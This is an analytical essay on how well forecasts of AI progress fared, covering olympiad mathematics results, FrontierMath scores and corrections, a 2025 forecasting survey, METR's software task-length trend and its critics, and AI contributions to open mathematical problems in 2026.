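Epoch AI's argument that little can be learned from the 2025 result depends on how hard the problems were. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems in steps of five, up to about 50. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025), a rating of 25 means a typical medium problem, the lowest level at which members of the top national teams might have trouble.

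| 2025 problem | Field | Rating | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and the problem that AlphaProof solved with a long case analysis in 2024 was rated 40. Problem 6, however, was harder than any problem an AI system had solved. No language model found the correct numerical answer, let alone a proof.

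The ratings are one person's judgement, but the students' marks are consistent with them. By average score, problem 3 was by far the easiest third or sixth problem since 2000, and problem 6 was the fourth hardest.

The proofs also looked familiar. On problem 1, a student can reduce the general case to a small one in a sentence by noticing that one of the lines in the figure must lie along a side of a triangle. Both models took paragraphs of algebra to do the same, perhaps because they lack spatial intuition. On problem 3, they substituted well-chosen numbers into the given condition, as people do.

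The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. As with long sums, a moderate gain on each part has a large effect on the whole. Raising the chance of solving each problem from 60% to 95% raises the chance of solving all five from 8% to 77%.

No problem in the 2025 contest had a rating between 25 and 50, so a model that could only just solve medium problems and one that could solve nearly everything would both have scored 35. The contest therefore gave little evidence for or against a new ability.

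The 2026 contest filled part of that gap. The gold cutoff fell from 35 points to 29, which suggests that strong students found the problems harder overall. The Chinese systems solved all six problems under official marking.

Problem 3 was also less routine than Problem 3 in 2025. Two players divide a stick. The first marks up to n points on it, then the second marks up to n more. They cut the stick at the marks and take turns choosing pieces. Contestants had to find what fraction of the stick the first player can be sure of getting. With one mark each, the answer is two thirds. The first player marks the stick a third of the way along, and the second can do no better than halve the longer part, which leaves three equal pieces. In general, the answer is 2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

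Evan Chen's (2026) proof in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* compares the total lengths of different groups of pieces and shows that two groups must be nearly equal. He also gives a counterexample with five marks that rules out the natural approach, in which the second player repeatedly works on the two longest pieces, and all strategies of that kind. Solving such a problem takes more than the obvious approach, but a system may manage it by generating and checking many proofs.

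Epoch AI's assessment of the 2025 problems still holds, since later success doesn't make those problems any harder. But anyone who inferred from it that AI systems were still far from solving hard olympiad problems would have been wrong within a year. Several systems have now reached the maximum score, so the olympiad is also saturated as a benchmark.

### Whether trends had made the gold predictable

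When Wei announced the result for OpenAI, he placed it on a scale of how long problems take top human solvers: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. On this scale, the gold medal was the next step in a regular series, and a forecaster who tracked the length of tasks models could do might have predicted it.

The dates support this only in part. Minerva reached 50% on MATH in June 2022, and o1-preview came close to 50% on the AIME in September 2024, so that tenfold increase in problem length took about 26 months. Another 26 months would have put the olympiad gold in November 2026, 16 months too late. Some analysts have estimated a faster pace since 2024, a tenfold increase every year, which would have predicted September 2025, two months late. The trend gave a good date only to someone who knew it had sped up. Nobody could have known that in 2022,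 and there was little data to support it even in early 2025. The scale is also rough, since its steps are round powers of ten and the three benchmarks have different pass marks.

Earlier results gave more specific warning of the gold medal. By 2024 a system that combined a language model with symbolic reasoning had solved 27 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. That July, Google scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff. A gold within a year was then no longer a remote possibility, whatever people had thought in 2022.

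Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof or a similar system a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. Google published no AlphaProof score that year, and Harmonic's comparable system, which also writes formal proofs, solved the first five problems. Epoch AI was right that an AI gold was likely, but it expected the medal to come from a specialised prover, and general language models also won gold.

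The best AI scores rose by one problem a year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, so there was no jump on this measure. The steadiness is partly a coincidence, because the problems, time limits and tools differed from year to year. Language models alone improved much more steeply between the USAMO in March 2025 and the IMO in July, but those results don't form a single series because the models tested in March were public and the ones that won gold in July were private.

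## FrontierMath and the 2025 survey: forecasts that were close

An olympiad has only six problems a year, and by late 2024 the best models had nearly saturated MATH. In November 2024 Epoch AI published a much harder benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians on 300 original problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Almost all the problems are private, which limits contamination.

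Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, though solutions may use more advanced tools. Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions that doctoral students meet early in their research. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve a problem, and several days for the hardest. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent a few weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with one checkable answer.

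Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how a program marks the answers. The model can use up to a million tokens and run Python code. It then has one chance to submit a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the writers aimed for problems that a guess would solve less than 1% of the time. Even so, models sometimes reached the right answer through an informal argument or a numerical pattern instead of a proof. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems between them, all by relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't fully justified.

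When FrontierMath launched in 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest ones and thought models might not be able to solve them for several years.

### Two scores for o3

About six weeks later OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported a score of 24%. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's highest score was 18.7%.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more test-time compute. The problems also differed. OpenAI tested o3 on an early set of 180, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. Chance may have contributed too, since it typically moves a score by two or three points on sets of that size.

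OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and can see most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that the company has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should do worse on the material that Epoch AI holds back. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on problems whose solutions were held back and 52% on the rest. In Tier 4, it scored 55% on the problems OpenAI doesn't have and 25% on those it does. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results make a large benefit unlikely for GPT-5.4 Pro, but they don't show whether o3 benefited.

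### From 2% to saturation

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Leading models | under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | 24% | – |
| July 2025 | Best model at the launch of Tier 4 | – | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 (corrected problems) | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
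| September 2026 (corrected problems) | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

The January and June rows come from two reports by the technology news site The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last row is OpenAI's own figure, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

FrontierMath changed between the GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 results, so the apparent enormous gain between them is not a direct comparison. OpenAI had found more mistakes in the benchmark than expected, and Epoch AI began a review in which AI models looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the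 original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

A correct solution to a faulty problem would often have been marked wrong, so a perfect mathematician might have scored only about two thirds on the old version. If a third of the Tier 4 problems were unanswerable, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% corresponds to about 57% of the sound ones, and the rise to 88% shrinks from 50 points to 31. The errors may also partly explain an earlier finding. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that any model had solved at least once in many attempts. In 32 runs of the benchmark, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had.

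GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. Later in September 2026, it solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI had once warned that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades, but it declared the tier saturated 14 months after launch.

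Its replacement, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, so nobody has to know the answers beforehand. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

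The first five rows below are benchmarks. The starting values are those that respondents saw before o3.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
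| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the code the model starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. The 1.13 result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models were not tested. The OSWorld comparison is also loose, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

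Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance of an increase for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model sufficiently helped someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

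More than a third of those who answered a typical question also gave an 80% interval. About 87% of these intervals contained the outcome on RE-Bench, SWE-bench and OSWorld, compared with 77% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. Respondents were therefore reasonably well calibrated on benchmarks but overconfident about revenue. However, all the intervals for a question are checked against the same outcome, so they provide seven tests of calibration rather than several hundred.

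### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecast

The FrontierMath median was off by less than a point, largely because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. Those who answered before OpenAI announced o3 had a median about 30 points too low, which o3 beat before the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 people in the final ranking, 138 who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after, and a different split of the same opinions would have produced a worse forecast.

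About half of the later group's error may come from the difference between two scores for o3. Respondents started from OpenAI's figure of 24%, but the outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, where o3 had scored about five points lower than OpenAI's figure.

Epoch AI's reviewer made the same mistake on a larger scale. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly pass 50% by December, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. He later concluded that he had read too much into o3's sudden gain, and that the tiers didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't. The faulty problems, which Epoch AI had not yet found when he reached this conclusion, may also have limited the highest possible score to about two thirds, which would have made 75% impossible.

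### Why Cybench, revenue and public attention went wrong

Cybench had the largest error of any benchmark. Respondents who explained their low forecasts often said the tasks were hard, without extending the existing trend. Others thought laboratories would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at attacking computers would attract scrutiny. AI Digest also gave respondents an outdated starting value of 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

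The revenue forecast had a similar problem. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many of those who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Some may have confused December's revenue multiplied by 12, which the question asked for, with revenue over the whole year, but this would not have changed the forecast of anyone who simply multiplied the starting figure.

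Some respondents expected many more people to become concerned about AI during the year because of job losses and worries about safety. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents gave the question little thought and picked a small round number. An answer of 2% may feel cautious, but it meant predicting that concern would more than quadruple.

The SWE-bench forecast of 88% was seven points too high, but the reasons behind it were mostly sound. Respondents noted that reasoning models suit programming, that laboratories train specifically for this benchmark, and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. The forecast was also close to the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved at least once, although no single model was that reliable.

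### Why these forecasts beat those of 2021

Compared with forecasters in the 2021 MATH contest, these respondents had a one-year horizon, recent scores to extrapolate and a training method that was already producing results. The short horizon can't by itself explain why their forecasts were close, because the first deadline in 2021 was only ten months away and the median forecast was still far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a newer example. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

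People who answered AI Digest's survey before o3 could already have known from o1 how much the new training helped with contest mathematics, but their FrontierMath forecast was still about 30 points too low.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, answered every question on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about practically every benchmark except FrontierMath. She made all her forecasts over the same horizon and with the same knowledge of reasoning models, but FrontierMath was then only five weeks old, and the only scores on it were near zero.

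The evidence therefore suggests that forecasts were close mainly because respondents had recent scores, especially scores from the newest kind of model on the same benchmark. Cybench fits this explanation, since the respondents forecasting it had an outdated score and often ignored the trend. Different people answered before and after o3, so comparing their forecasts isn't a controlled experiment. The survey also hardly tested whether people can foresee a break in the trend, because 2025 didn't bring a change of method as large as the one in 2024.

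The respondents' expectation of fast progress probably helped them as well, but it's hard to say how much. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, says accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the respondents' median date of 2030 is on track. That inference is weak because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well.

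### The 2026 survey so far

AI Futures Project and AI Digest closed their next survey on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Its FrontierMath question is about the best score on Tier 4 by 31 December, so there is no official result yet.

In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market on the same question, prices after GPT-5.4's result imply a median of about 68%. Traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, the same as in an earlier Manifold snapshot. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. The market's rules accept a corrected version of similar difficulty, but they exclude systems that cost more than paying people to do the same work. At the time of trading, nobody knew that the test was full of errors, which may have made a score of 90% impossible on the old problems.

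Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 have had mixed results. In January she expected AI to score about 80% on Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5 passed that in June on the corrected problems. She also predicted a rise from 154 to 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, slightly ahead of a straight-line path to 169. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would not yet write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In *Hurtling through 2026*, her review five months before the deadline, she writes that she first thought this prediction was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

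## Software tasks measured by length: a steady trend

After models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, scores on its replacement started again near zero. METR's time horizon avoids this reset because it is a task length, measured in human working time, and has no maximum. A single trend line can therefore cover every model since 2019.

### From human working time to the 50% point

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest takes 30 hours. The method has four steps:

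1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. They had about five years of experience on average and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.
2. Each model attempts every task about eight times, with software that lets it use tools. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
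3. The researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results, with h and β chosen to match them best:

   probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. They find the length h at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's time horizon.

A model with a one-hour horizon and a typical β of 0.86 will complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

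The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, and a model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chances vary from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

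### The doubling time and its uncertainty

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). It grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would change little.

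In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) with the enlarged collection, compared with 165 days with the old one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, although the two sets of models also differed slightly.

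| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

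The last row comes from Lee (2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* explains why the interval is so wide. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those.

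Three months later Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, and METR added a notice that measurements above that length are unreliable with these tasks. The tasks in the January collection are therefore too short for the newest models, and forecasters have to rely on older data. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October paper that extends the trend to tasks that take a working year, excludes every model above 16 hours.

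On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

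### From one hour to forty

The doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. A forty-hour horizon, about a working week, is 40 times as long as a one-hour horizon:

number of doublings = log₂(40 ÷ 1) = 5.3

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach forty hours in 37 months, in March 2028. If it doubles every four months, it would take 21 months, until November 2026.

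The fast rate looks closer so far. For a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slow rate predicted a horizon of about 3 hours and the fast rate 8. Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the slow prediction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an indirect estimate for late 2026 by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Todd inferred from Anthropic's own capability index that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This almost exactly matches the four-month rate, but the estimate assumes that the old relation between the index and the horizon still holds.

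### How forecasts from the trend have fared

Horizons grew quickly, but not as quickly as some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, recalls seeing fairly good arguments that an eight-hour horizon might arrive by August 2025 as laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR initially measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

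*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, included a time-horizon curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read it as forecasting a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes, and the record was still only about three hours in May 2026.

Forecasts that stayed near the original trend have been too low. In late 2025, the median forecast in the play-money market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was about nine hours, and traders gave a 15% chance to a result of 16 hours or more. Months before the deadline, Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours.

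In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model's time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She explains her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The best model stood at about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December, and she added some for the possibility that progress had sped up. A four-month doubling time throughout would have given almost 50 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with a time horizon of 12 hours, half her forecast for December.

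If the estimates are taken at face value, Opus 4.6 was a jump of about six months over Opus 4.5 at the seven-month doubling rate, or two to three months at the four-month rate. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that there may have been no jump.

The LEAP panel answered questions about the same measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These concerned the horizon for 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published that June, gives the median forecasts:

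| Group | Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours, so both expert groups were in effect using the original seven-month rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the expert groups' forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

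The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, or about nine months at the slow rate, so tasks would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. A date of 2030 requires a sharp slowdown, and the data showed no sign of one. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, but the medians alone don't show them.

Kwa and colleagues also made a longer-range forecast, whose outcome is not yet known. They extended the original trend to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central date of mid-2029. Using the faster 2024–2025 rate, they put about half the probability before the end of 2027, but they had little confidence in that rate because it was based on only seven models. However, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, even doubling every seven months would reach 167 hours by spring 2028, a year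 before their central date.

### Are the tasks too few and too neat?

In late 2025, METR's collection had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one or two extra successes in that range could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and that laboratories train heavily on the same kinds of work. METR's larger collection weakened the first objection for a few months, until models became too capable for that collection too. The second objection still applies, because if laboratories concentrate on programming and cybersecurity, the trend describes progress in the skills they chose to improve.

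Another criticism, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the people who set the times are a small and biased sample. Kwa and colleagues had found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. METR replies that a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, and that its times probably overstate what an expert familiar with the project would need. At the contractors' ratio of 5 to 18, a 12-hour horizon could mean anything from 40 minutes to 2.4 hours for such an expert.

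Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, they involve no other people, they rarely require saving a limited resource, and mistakes seldom do lasting harm. Kwa and colleagues had listed these differences from real work and tried to measure their effect. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on neater ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If that is true of real work, results on neat tasks overstate what models can do today but not how fast they are improving.

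Later evidence confirms the lower level. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog cites a METR result in which the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to 8 when software maintainers, instead of automatic tests, judged its work. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

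Evidence on the pace comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Running METR's curve through each pair of figures gives a very rough horizon:

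| Success required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% success horizon on real work doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. The horizon itself is much shorter than Todd's 30 to 40 hours, but researchers who know their own projects well work faster than contractors. Dividing Todd's figure by 5 to 18 to adjust for this gives about 2 to 8 hours, so the difference in working speed alone might account for the gap.

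The horizon at 80% success hardly moved. The figures in that row are less certain because they are far below the length of the shortest tasks used to calculate them. However, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and gives about nine minutes for Google. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead readers about both the level and the growth of AI's ability. The evidence covers only a few months, but it supports him for reliable work inside these companies, though not for work where success half the time is useful.

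### Why 50%, and what a doubling means

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it can't show whether models are reliable. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. METR replies that the two have grown in parallel, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days in the original study, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that this holds for real work.

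METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. For the same agent, METR's logistic curve, with the typical slope used above, gives between 3 and 4 minutes.

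Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI systems instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was at the start of this range in 2023 and o1's was past the end by December 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from measuring progress in human time. This effect can't explain the later growth from 2 hours to 12.

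### Mathematics and other fields

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) introduces a study of how horizons differ between fields. Horizons also grew roughly exponentially outside software, but their lengths differed greatly, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Contest mathematics was close to software. The study estimated horizons of very roughly one to three hours for the best models of mid-2025, with a doubling time of a few months.

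The figure for mathematics is less reliable than the one for software. A strong student needs about ten minutes for an AIME problem, so a horizon of an hour or more on such contests comes from extending the curve beyond the longest problems in the test. The figure is also weak evidence about research, where a problem may have no known answer and nobody knows how long a person would need.

### Why the same growth can look sudden

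A steadily growing horizon can still produce a sudden pass on another test. Consider an exam of five tasks that each take a skilled person four hours, where a candidate must complete all five. If success on each task is independent and follows METR's curve with the slope used above, the chance of passing is:

| Time horizon | Chance on one task | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 36% | 0.6% |
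| 4 hours | 50% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 11% |
| 16 hours | 77% | 27% |
| 32 hours | 86% | 46% |

With a four-month doubling time, the model goes from almost certain failure to nearly even odds in 16 months, although its horizon grows at a constant rate. Exact-match scoring produces the same kind of jump on long sums. The exam results alone would show a series of failures and then a pass, with no trend to extrapolate. Someone who tracked the horizon could have predicted the pass, provided they knew how long the exam's tasks take people and how many of them the model had to get right.

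## The Millennium Prize Problems in 2026

Forecasters could not use the trend in task length to predict when the Millennium Prize Problems would be solved, because nobody knows how long they take people to solve. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI, or people working with it, solved two more within eleven weeks that autumn.

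### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The first widely noticed result of the year concerned how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős used a rescaled square grid to get about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The exponent in his formula approaches 1 as n grows. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) published arrangements in which the exponent exceeds 1 by at least a fixed positive amount. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that this amount can be 0.014.

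OpenAI had tried a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems without preparing it for this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, which uses tools from algebraic number theory that few people had thought relevant. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result by an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

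Such announcements had not always been reliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that were already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The results of summer 2026 were real. In July Anthropic's best model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. In August OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems, an achievement that the maintainer of the Erdős database rated above the May result.

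September brought the first Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

Here ν is the viscosity, p the pressure (for a fluid of density 1) and f an outside force. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blow-up. The official rules accept either a proof that this never happens without a force or an example in which it happens under a smooth force. Mathematicians can easily write down a flow that blows up and solve the equation for the force that would drive it, but that force usually stops being smooth as well.

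Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had come close to a solution by hand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the total force was too rough to qualify. OpenAI's agents found a combination that kept the total force smooth.

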